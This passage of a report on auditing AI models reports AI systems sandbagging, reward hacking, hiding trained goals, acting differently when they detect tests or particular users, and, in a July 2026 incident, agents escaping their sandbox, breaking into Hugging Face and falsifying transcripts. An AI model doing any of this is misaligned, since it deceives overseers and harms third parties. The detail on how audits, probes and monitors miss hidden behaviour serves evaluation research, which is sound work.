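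The bound also assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of real use. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 involves a person in a mental health crisis. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would have only about a 3 percent chance of including one. The auditor could write 3,000 crisis prompts instead, but the bound would then apply only to conversations like those the auditor imagined. Sending 30 prompts 100 times each does not amount to 3,000 independent trials either. Test results also fail to represent real use if the model detects a test and behaves differently. AISI acknowledges that its automated tests do not mirror real use, and advises against making strong claims based on them alone.

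Attackers do not choose prompts at random either. A jailbreak may be so unusual that no random sample would contain it, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly and share it. Even an unskilled attacker can keep trying. If each independent attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success, 3,000 attempts give a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. At ten cents an attempt, a success would cost about $100 on average. For this reason, OpenAI suggests that evaluators consider the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate.

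### Whether a test measures what it names

A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is supposed to measure. A large sample does not help if the test measures something else. METR, for example, estimates how long a task an AI agent can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, people then reviewed the runs and found that the model had sometimes engaged in reward hacking, which means exploiting shortcuts to get a high score without doing the intended work. When METR excluded those runs, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

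OpenAI lists other problems that evaluators should look for. A score can be too high because the answers were in the model's training data or the model found them online. It can be too low because the task is impossible, or because the model refuses to attempt it or deliberately underperforms. Evaluators can detect some of these problems by reading a sample of the runs, and OpenAI wants reports to state how any confirmed cases affected the score.

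A test can also work as designed and still cover too little of the property being audited. For example, equal numbers of men and women in generated images don't establish that a generator is unbiased, because it may still show them doing different things. *Strike a POSE* (2026), an audit of four image generators, found that the images more often showed men working with tools and women idle or posing. The jobs with the largest gaps varied between generators, so the results for one could not be applied to the others.

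Safety tests have this problem too, because it would be dangerous to test directly whether a model can help someone cause mass harm. AISI uses safer tasks as proxies and says evaluators must check with experts that the proxies are appropriate. In one common format, an agent has to find a hidden piece of text in a target computer system. Success shows some hacking skill, but not necessarily the ability to attack a company whose staff are watching for intruders.

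One check is to compare the results with those of a more realistic method. In an uplift study, researchers measure whether people perform a task better with the model than with existing tools such as internet search. Such studies are slow and costly, so AISI's 2024 plan began with automated tests that take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. Worrying results would lead to more manual work, then to full expert red teaming and possibly an uplift study, which can take several weeks. AISI did not yet know how well the quick tests predicted the results of the longer ones. If a quick test misses a danger, nobody will run the longer test that might have found it.

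### Harms that evaluators rarely test

Developers and outside researchers also neglect some harms. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 183 sources published after release, most by third parties. The study looked for evaluations of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. It scored the detail on each from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for one that readers could properly understand.

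Developers' reports scored 0.72 on average, and third-party evaluations scored 2.62. The comparison somewhat favors third parties, because the researchers searched for outside studies on these subjects but scored developers' reports on all seven, including subjects the reports did not mention. The scores also measure only what developers published, so a developer that tested for bias and kept the results private would score zero on bias.

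Third parties concentrated on a few subjects. For models from North American developers, Reuel and colleagues counted 798 evaluations of sensitive content, but only 88 of privacy and 86 of environmental impact. They found no evaluations of data and moderation labour, which only about 12 percent of developers' reports mentioned. Outside researchers also focused mostly on popular models, so they may overlook problems in less widely used ones.

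Developers' reporting on bias and environmental costs declined over time. In interviews, one employee of a for-profit developer said companies often run evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies avoid reporting environmental costs because they do not want to look bad. Some of the missing evaluations are also difficult, because researchers lack reliable ways to measure privacy risks.

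More outside testing could fill some of these gaps, for example by checking whether a less popular model leaks personal information. But no set of prompts can reveal how much electricity a developer used for training or how it treated the people who labelled its data. Auditors need the developer's own records to answer those questions.

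## Can auditors detect behaviour that a model hides?

Output tests can mislead an auditor if the model behaves differently during testing. A model might deliberately score badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging, or pursue a goal that it never mentions. Auditors have tools for finding such behaviour, but it is hard to know how well the tools work because nobody knows for certain whether a real model is hiding something. If an audit finds nothing, the model may be harmless or the auditor may have missed something.

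Researchers use auditing games to test whether auditors can detect hidden behaviour. One team trains a model to have a known flaw, and a second team tries to find it without knowing how the first team trained the model. Researchers call a model with a planted flaw a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. Some games also include harmless models, so that auditors can't succeed by reporting a flaw in every model.

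Marks and colleagues ran an influential game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They trained a language model to please reward models, the programs that grade its answers during reinforcement learning, and to conceal this goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found the goal. One technique that helped was the sparse autoencoder, a tool for inspecting a model's internal computations.

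Four teams are too few to give a reliable detection rate, and a team cannot play again once it knows the answer. AI agents can repeat the game because they start afresh each time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its computations found the goal in 13 percent of attempts. It often fixated on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. These figures may be too high, because Anthropic had also used the game to develop the agent.

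### How the tools work

Anthropic found that auditors won this game mainly by searching the training data and inspecting the model's computations. The search was semantic, so it looked for passages close in meaning to a query even if they used different words. An auditor who suspects a strange preference can use this kind of search to check whether the training data describes it, if the developer shares the data.

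Interpretability tools work on activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes each token. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations into "features", each ideally corresponding to one concept. The auditor looks at which features are active and forms a hypothesis. In one run, Anthropic's agent used interpretability to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with the model.

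Other tools use the same numbers differently:

- A logit lens converts activations from a middle layer into the words they would produce if the model stopped there.
- An activation oracle is a second language model that answers questions about activations in plain language.
- A probe is a simple classifier that sorts activations into categories, such as honest and deceptive.
- Steering adds numbers to the activations to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction, such as greater honesty.

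Further training can reveal an ability that a model hides. If the model has the ability, training on a single correct example may be enough to restore its performance. A model without the ability should improve much less.

### A game about deliberate underperformance

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these tools at AISI. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, each of the two scored at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test, showing that it could do better than it did without the password. The other three models were harmless, though two had odd habits.

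The team of three or four auditors had 160 person-hours to study the models and could compare them with a weaker model they knew was harmless. They then had another 80 person-hours when they could also train the models. To classify a model correctly, they had to put the probability of sandbagging at at least 90 percent for a sandbagger and at most 50 percent for a harmless model.

| Model | What it was | Auditors' estimate without training | Estimate with training |
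|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, with odd verbal habits | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of the weaker model, with extra layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. In the first phase, they relied mostly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, and afterwards they wrote that Cedar was "the only model that should be deployed". They suspected Yew, which was the trusted model in disguise, because they had expected a more capable model and its ordinary mistakes looked deliberate. They probably also exaggerated their estimates to meet the 90 percent rule.

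Probes gave better evidence. Cedar's deception scores were clearly elevated across many tests, but some harmless habits also raised the scores, and the auditors did not trust the probes enough to change their verdict.

Training Cedar on one correct answer exposed it by raising its scores sharply. The auditors ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points, although the password had added only 13. The same method also raised the score of Baobab, a harmless model, by 10 points on science questions, so an improvement does not prove that a model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend such training mainly as a way to remove possible sandbagging. Auditors can then measure the trained model's ability to judge how dangerous it could be, without deciding whether it had been hiding anything.

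The game had only one team of auditors and a few models, so its results cannot be used to estimate a general detection rate. In an earlier trial with simpler models, the auditors detected one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms. The final game was also more like auditing a dishonest developer than auditing a model that had started sandbagging by itself, because the researchers had directly trained the models to underperform. The models therefore did not need to reason about underperforming in text that the auditors could read.

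### Detection rates across 56 models

AuditBench covers more kinds of hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 versions of the Llama 3.3 70B model. The behaviours included constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests and a habit of giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. They taught each model its behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit to it. Before this second step, the models taught with documents admitted to their behaviour in response to about 51 percent of test prompts, according to the researchers' summary of the work. After the stronger of the two methods, they did so for about 2 percent.

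An AI agent then investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tools available to the agent | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus messages that the model writes as if it were the user | 53.2% |
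| Chat, plus answers whose first words the auditor supplies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for the tool. When the agent had to write its own prompts, these tools did no better than ordinary chat.

Interpretability tools helped mainly with the easiest models, those taught with documents and given the weaker training against admissions. On these, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. The gain was sometimes much larger. The agent recognised one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles, though two of the prompting tools reached 15. On the hardest models, taught with conversations and given the stronger training, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage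 points.

These rates do not account for false alarms, because every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour and wrong guesses were not penalised. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) gave an AI auditor transcripts from an unmodified Llama model. When the prompt forbade the model from denying that it had a goal, the auditor reached the correct conclusion, that there was no hidden behaviour, in only 8 percent of attempts. With two other prompts, it did so about half the time. Its usual mistake was to report a vague goal of keeping users engaged, which could fit almost any chatbot. Anyone who uses such an agent in an audit also needs to run it on harmless models to measure how often it raises false alarms.

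### Why a good tool may not help

Some tools that produced useful evidence on their own did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". It arose partly because the agent underused its tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without help from a second model, the agent never used that tool.

Tools could also distract auditing agents. Some agents received summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program whose standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model roughly a third as often as agents without them, and many pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. Steering models toward honesty caused a similar problem, because it often made them admit to faults they did not have.

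Relevant evidence did not always lead auditors to the right conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never checked for cheating. AISI's human auditors had similar difficulty with the probes, which pointed to Cedar but were hard to interpret. A trial of an auditing tool should therefore include the people or agents who will use it.

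### AI agents that run audits

Petri can also automate much of an audit. A researcher writes a short description of a scenario, and an "auditor" model acts it out with the model under test, playing the user and simulating the results of any tools. A "judge" model then scores the transcript for deception and other misbehaviour. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and AISI uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see the results as neutral.

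*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's audit on five models. Three had been trained to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and two were harmless. Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to study the results and classified all five models correctly.

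Petri's overall report and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Its judge had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but the flagged transcripts were hard to notice among thousands of others. Even the harmless models in the game misbehaved more than the released version of Claude, which made the averages harder to tell apart. The researcher succeeded by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. The test was easy in one respect, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

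### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers know about it partly because some models mention the test in their reasoning.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes two sources of clues that a model is being tested. Some clues come from the task, such as giving the model unusual authority, and the auditor may need these to test a particular behaviour. Others come from careless details, such as a user who acts implausibly or tools that return inconsistent results. Anthropic rewrote its scenarios and added a program that checks each of the auditor model's messages and sends back any that seem unrealistic to be rewritten. On Claude models, the two changes reduced mentions of being tested by a median of 47.3 percent.

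Anthropic expects these changes to reduce unspoken awareness too, but has no firm evidence of how much. The changes also made some opportunities for misbehaviour so subtle that models missed them. A model may therefore misbehave less in a more realistic test only because it did not notice the opportunity.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real instructions, tools and code from deployed systems. On their measure of how hard it is to tell a test from real use, the average score rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly, which suggests that the less realistic tests had not greatly distorted that result. Other behaviours may be more sensitive to how realistic a test is. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless researchers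 specify which kind of awareness they measured.

### Behaviour that depends on the user

A model may also behave differently depending on who seems to be asking. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues studied this in *User awareness in frontier models*, published in August 2026 by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab. They gave Claude the details of 280 users, divided equally among well-known AI figures, invented employees of the same organisations, celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans. Claude then predicted its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded answers and responded to borderline harmful requests.

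The average effects were small. Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said with well-known AI figures than with ordinary users, and it gave them grades 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. The effects were larger for some figures, such as Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. With her, Claude's confidence fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. Of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence with Askell, and the drop was statistically significant for 16 of them. These results are the models' predictions about themselves, which may differ from what they would do.

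Reading a model's reasoning would not reliably reveal that its answers shift with the user's identity. An older model, GLM-4.6, mentioned the user's identity in 64 percent of its reasoning traces, and the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 63 percent. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3 percent, although their answers still shifted. Some software, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, gives the model the user's email address, so auditors who log in under their own names may see different behaviour from what other users see. Auditors who use only invented names could miss behaviour reserved for particular people.

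Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, concludes that auditors cannot rely on test environments alone. He told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors need to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on its study, objects that reviewing random samples of real use would not help auditors anticipate new problems.

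Their disagreement is partly about what an audit is for. Sampling real use would show whether good behaviour in tests carries over to what people already do with a model, but not how the model would behave on a new kind of task, which an auditor may need to know before release. In an intermediate approach, Treutlein and colleagues took transcripts of real work and had a new model redo one of the AI's turns. This allows realistic testing before release, but Steinhardt's objection still applies because the tasks come from the past.

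### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

Planted flaws can be unrealistically easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that researchers had trained on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking. They compared each model's activations on the first few tokens of unrelated text before and after this training. The differences often revealed the subject. An AI agent given these differences was more than 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than agents that could only chat with the model. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace. Ordinary training covers many subjects, so an auditor cannot count on finding such a clear trace in a real model.

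In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give models the same harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often, but the success of interpretability tools still varied widely. The tools often did worse when the researchers had worked the quirk into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in larger ones.

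The training used to plant a flaw can also make the flaw artificially hard to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that training 80 models to follow hidden decision rules had damaged their general conversation and reasoning. They planted the same rules again with a gentler method, and the logit lens's performance improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. A tool that fails on a damaged model might therefore work on an undamaged one.

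Auditing games provide good evidence that a method can fail, and they allow fair comparisons of tools on the same models. Their detection rates do not carry over to other models. For example, the best tool's 58 percent detection rate in AuditBench does not estimate the chance that an audit would find a flaw in a commercial chatbot. Some evidence suggests that the tools also work on behaviour that nobody planted. Anthropic's agents found several unexpected behaviours in Claude 4, including a tendency to drift into what the company calls "spiritual bliss", but nobody knows how many others they missed.

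## What access do auditors need, and what have companies given them?

Auditors in these games did better when they could search a model's training data or inspect its computations. Auditors of a commercial model can use these methods only if the developer agrees. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that most outside evaluators have instead tested models through an API, without seeing the systems in which developers build and use them. In 2026, a few companies began letting evaluators see more.

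### What each kind of access allows

Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in a 2024 conference paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They wanted auditors to see the model's internals and information about its training and the filters around it. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) summarise the paper's objections to black-box testing in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. An auditor can try only a limited number of inputs, and chooses them according to assumptions that may be wrong. The auditor may also misidentify what caused an answer without knowing how the developer designed the model.

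The table shows what an auditor gains from each kind of access.

| Access | What an auditor can learn | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the released product responds to chosen inputs | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Model without safeguards | The most the model can do | How the released version behaves |
| Raw reasoning | Whether the model wrote about a test or a plan to deceive | Reasoning that the model did not write down |
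| Weights and activations | What interpretability tools and further training reveal | How the company uses and supervises the model |
| Training data | Whether the model had seen the test answers, or where an odd behaviour came from | How the model behaves in new situations |
| Documents and logs | Whether records support the company's claims | Practices that nobody recorded |
| Staff | How people make decisions in practice | Anything they are unwilling to tell an outsider |
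| Internal systems | Whether safeguards work on the company's own AI agents | Changes after the auditor leaves |

Suppose a released chatbot answers 2 of 100 questions about nerve agents. It may be unable to answer the other 98, or it may be refusing to. An auditor can tell which by testing a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, add that an auditor can measure how well the safeguards work by testing both versions.

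More limited access also helps. If the developer reveals the probability of each possible next word, an auditor can see how likely the model is to answer "yes" without asking the same question hundreds of times and counting the answers. Seeing the training data can change how an auditor interprets a result. For example, GPT-4 could draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. This looked impressive, but Bucknall and colleagues point out that people had posted many TikZ drawings of animals online, so the model may have learned from similar examples.

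Auditors also need to know which version they are testing. A company could submit a cautious version for the audit and release a more permissive one that customers prefer. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identification number, so that an auditor could check that the audited and released versions match without learning how the model works. The company would still have to assign the numbers honestly, although cryptography might eventually provide proof that it had.

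Testing even the right version of a model may miss behavior that appeared earlier in training. While OpenAI was training its o3 model, the rate at which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2 percent to more than 20 percent. Charnock and colleagues warn that signs of deception can also increase during training and then become hidden, because the model stops writing such thoughts down or learns to phrase them innocently. They therefore want auditors to test copies of the model that the developer saves during training. Developers could provide them through an API, and the tests could run alongside the training without delaying a release.

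### Why companies restrict access

In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers. The complete model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Developers worry about leaks like this one and about rivals learning their training methods.

Hurel and colleagues examined these risks for RUSI, a London defence think tank, with support from Google. They ran three workshops and drew on 39 experts, some of them from AI companies. They rated how much each kind of access adds to dangers such as model theft, tampering and stolen passwords. They gave the highest risk rating to permission to alter a model's internals, because someone who misused it could remove safeguards or plant a hidden behaviour. They rated permission to send prompts among the least risky kinds of access overall, but high for jailbreaks. A competitor could also use prompts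 to collect large numbers of a model's answers and train a copy on them. In 2025, OpenAI said the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this.

Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Several of their real examples, including DeepSeek, did not involve auditors. The examples are evidence that such thefts and leaks can happen, but not that auditors often cause them.

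Many of the safeguards for auditor access are ordinary security practices. A developer can vet the auditor's staff, require a physical security key at login, record each session and set passwords to expire when the work ends. The contract can require the auditor to destroy data afterwards and report any breach.

Companies and auditors also lack agreed terms for how much access an audit needs. Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for access and describe decisions about it as ad hoc. They suggest three common levels, AL1 to AL3, which correspond to black-box, gray-box and white-box access. These levels describe what the auditor can see, unlike the AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit supports. Hurel and colleagues do not try to define how much access is sufficient, so a developer and an auditor could use the same labels and still disagree about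 which level an audit needs.

### Why auditors need privacy too

Auditors also have reasons to keep their test questions secret. If a developer sees them, the questions may end up in the training data of its next model, which could then score well without having improved. Tests about weapons or hacking can also contain dangerous information.

Bucknall and colleagues use sets to define a problem of mutual privacy between a model's owner and its evaluator. Let *P*ₘ be the information that the owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and *R*ₑ the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. There is a privacy problem if these sets overlap (*P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ ≠ ∅). The problem is mutual if the owner also needs information that the evaluator wants to keep private (*P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ ≠ ∅). For example, the evaluator may need the model's weights, while the owner may want to watch the evaluator's work to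 make sure that nobody misuses them. Watching would show the owner the test questions, which the evaluator wants to keep private.

When an auditor tests a model through the developer's API, the developer can record every prompt. Some developers offer not to keep customers' data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. For this reason, the organisers of the reasoning test ARC-AGI tested o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set.

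A company that knows a test in detail can make its product behave differently during the test. Some Volkswagen cars contained software that recognised the official US emissions test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and made the emission controls less effective at other times. An AI developer would not need software to detect a test, because it runs the model on its own computers and usually knows when evaluators are testing it.

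Audits can also suffer when auditors keep their methods secret from the developer. After METR (then called ARC) audited an Anthropic model, Anthropic employees wrote that they could have helped METR find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get much of this benefit from deeper access, though they might spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows. The best arrangement probably depends on the test, because a fixed set of questions loses its value once the developer has seen it, while an open-ended search for problems can benefit from the developer's advice.

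### Methods for secure access

The simplest way to protect a model during an audit is to have the auditor work at the company's office. In some US patent cases, lawyers read the other side's source code on secured computers and cannot take copies away. An AI company can similarly give auditors a supervised room and a company laptop, and check their notes before they leave. These measures reduce the risk of a leak, but they may let the company watch the auditor's tests.

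Companies can also disclose material in stages. Charnock and colleagues describe a proposal from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. At first, the evaluator would write tests for the developer to run on its unfinished models. Later, the evaluator could inspect the training more directly. The developer could begin by sharing a random sample of its training tasks, since these are sensitive mainly in bulk.

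Other methods aim to reveal only an agreed result. For example, an auditor might write a program that searches the training data for a particular book, and the developer would run it and return a yes or no. In one such proposal, by Trask and colleagues in 2023, the developer reads and approves the program first, so it learns what the auditor is looking for. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. It could prove that a private model achieved a certain score, but the auditing schemes that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed also assume that the developer can see the test.

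A secure enclave could protect both sides. It is an isolated part of a processor, designed so that even the computer's operator cannot read what happens inside. The developer would supply the model, the auditor would supply the test, and only the score would come out. In 2024, Trask and colleagues demonstrated a version, but it could run only benchmarks and let the evaluator see the model's architecture. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest a neutral intermediary who sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but both sides would have to trust the intermediary, and the developer would give up some control.

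Auditors of the largest models have worked through hosted interfaces and, more recently, in the companies' own offices. Both methods protect the developer better than the auditor. In early 2025, Bucknall and colleagues wrote that enclaves were at an early stage, and they knew of no cryptographic work aimed at proving that a company was not recording an auditor's prompts. Hurel and colleagues recommend enclaves in their 2026 report but give no example of a frontier audit that used one.

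### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* was also a trial of deeper access. For an assessment covering 16 February to 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. The companies also answered a detailed questionnaire about their models' capabilities and how they used and monitored AI internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this access "unprecedented".

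METR used this access to examine whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against security measures. An evaluator with access only to released models could not have tested these agents.

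METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. The companies received a draft of the public report a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments, but they had no right to approve the report. METR had more independence than under some earlier agreements, which required it to submit evaluation reports for approval.

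The companies still had considerable influence. Each could withdraw without a public announcement until it had approved the use of its information. They could also remove or anonymise non-public details, and METR told readers about a specific redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that it removed some interesting supporting details without saying where.

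METR also writes that its need for good relationships with the companies affected the project's design and some of its judgements. For example, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and disclosing these compromises makes them easier to assess. However, readers cannot tell from the report which of the four companies is safest, and they would not know if a fifth had joined and then withdrawn.

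### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get access like that of the developer's employees, usually while working in its offices. They can try out internal systems, question the people who run them and read internal records. Charnock and colleagues describe two such assessments from 2026.

The first began when an Anthropic employee approached METR. One METR staff member then spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about, including some that were hard to spot without detailed knowledge of its infrastructure. The results, published in March, are good evidence that an insider's view can reveal problems that outside testing would miss. But one person examined only part of the monitoring system, and METR does not mention checking whether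 staff responded properly to alerts. The visit happened only once, and plans for another are tentative.

The second assessment followed an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They had planned two, but OpenAI agreed to further visits so that they could resolve questions about the evidence. For instance, they asked how OpenAI had assembled its data and requested a more complete set of transcripts.

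According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, about 1,200 agents had been communicating through an unauthorised message board. The investigators had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. Around 10 percent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and agents had falsified parts of what remained. There was far too much material to read in six days, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues put the cost of this analysis at about $400,000.

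The investigators could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI also chose the period they examined, 7 to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the full account, including what happened before and after the attack, comes from OpenAI's own report. The independent investigation is therefore strong evidence about what the agents did that week, but not about whether the problem began earlier.

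The agreement let OpenAI redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR states that the report identifies every redaction important to its conclusions. Readers must take METR's word for this, though METR is better placed to judge than anyone else outside OpenAI.

### Seven choices in designing an assessment

Charnock and colleagues use these early cases, and inspections in other industries, to identify seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should settle in advance.

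| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, security controls on those agents, whether models behave as intended, or other subjects | At least the first three |
| How should they gather information? | Internal systems, staff or documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long should the assessment last? | A fixed period, until the work is complete, or continuously | Continuously |
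| When should it happen? | When the company chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuous work, plus targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms should apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all four before starting |
| What should become public? | Nothing, the fact of the review, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
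| Who should hear about serious concerns? | No set person, a senior employee, the board or a government body | A named senior employee, then the board if necessary |

Charnock and colleagues argue for continuous assessment because developers often change their models, monitoring and tools. An evaluator on a fixed visit may run out of time just as something suspicious appears, and nobody would know whether a later change had undone a fix. The US nuclear regulator deals with a similar problem by keeping at least two resident inspectors at each plant. Continuous assessment of AI companies would require evaluators to commit staff permanently, and few organisations are qualified. Until it is feasible, Charnock and colleagues accept regular visits, with extra ones after important events, as a weaker substitute.

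Each way of timing a visit has a drawback. A company that chooses the date may invite evaluators when it expects a good result. A regular schedule gives staff time to prepare, for instance by selecting the most favourable documents. Investigations after an incident depend on the company reporting it. Unannounced visits avoid these problems, but the company may have to arrange security checks at short notice or pause a training run.

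Evaluators cannot know at the start everything they will need to see. Charnock and colleagues therefore want companies to grant requests for relevant information by default and to explain any refusal. The contract should also include a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue evaluators for testing in good faith within the agreed limits.

These recommendations go well beyond what companies have tried. For example, Charnock and colleagues know of no earlier embedded assessment that tested the security controls on internal agents, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how one would work in practice. They regard telling governments about unresolved dangers as a later step, because companies may not agree to it while assessments are voluntary.

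### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

After the Hugging Face investigation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We must pace the frontier*. According to Charnock and colleagues, he wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to host embedded evaluators. The evaluators would have "ongoing access", with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could redact information that was commercially sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to a third party or a security risk, but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

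OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then committed on X to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues describe only Amodei's commitment as an ongoing arrangement. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for embedded assessments.

These commitments had not yet been fulfilled when Charnock and colleagues wrote in September 2026. The two assessments they describe were short and limited, and both took place before the commitments were made. Amodei's promise requires evaluators who stay and can follow up on what they find, so another visit of a few weeks to Anthropic would not fulfil it.

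### Capture, redaction and access to people

Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may become reluctant to criticise them. They may also hope to work for the company later, or need its permission to return. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators disclose their connections to the company, take turns on site, have co-workers who are not on site review their findings, and wait before accepting a job at the company. Some senior US bank examiners have to wait a year before they can work for a bank they supervised.

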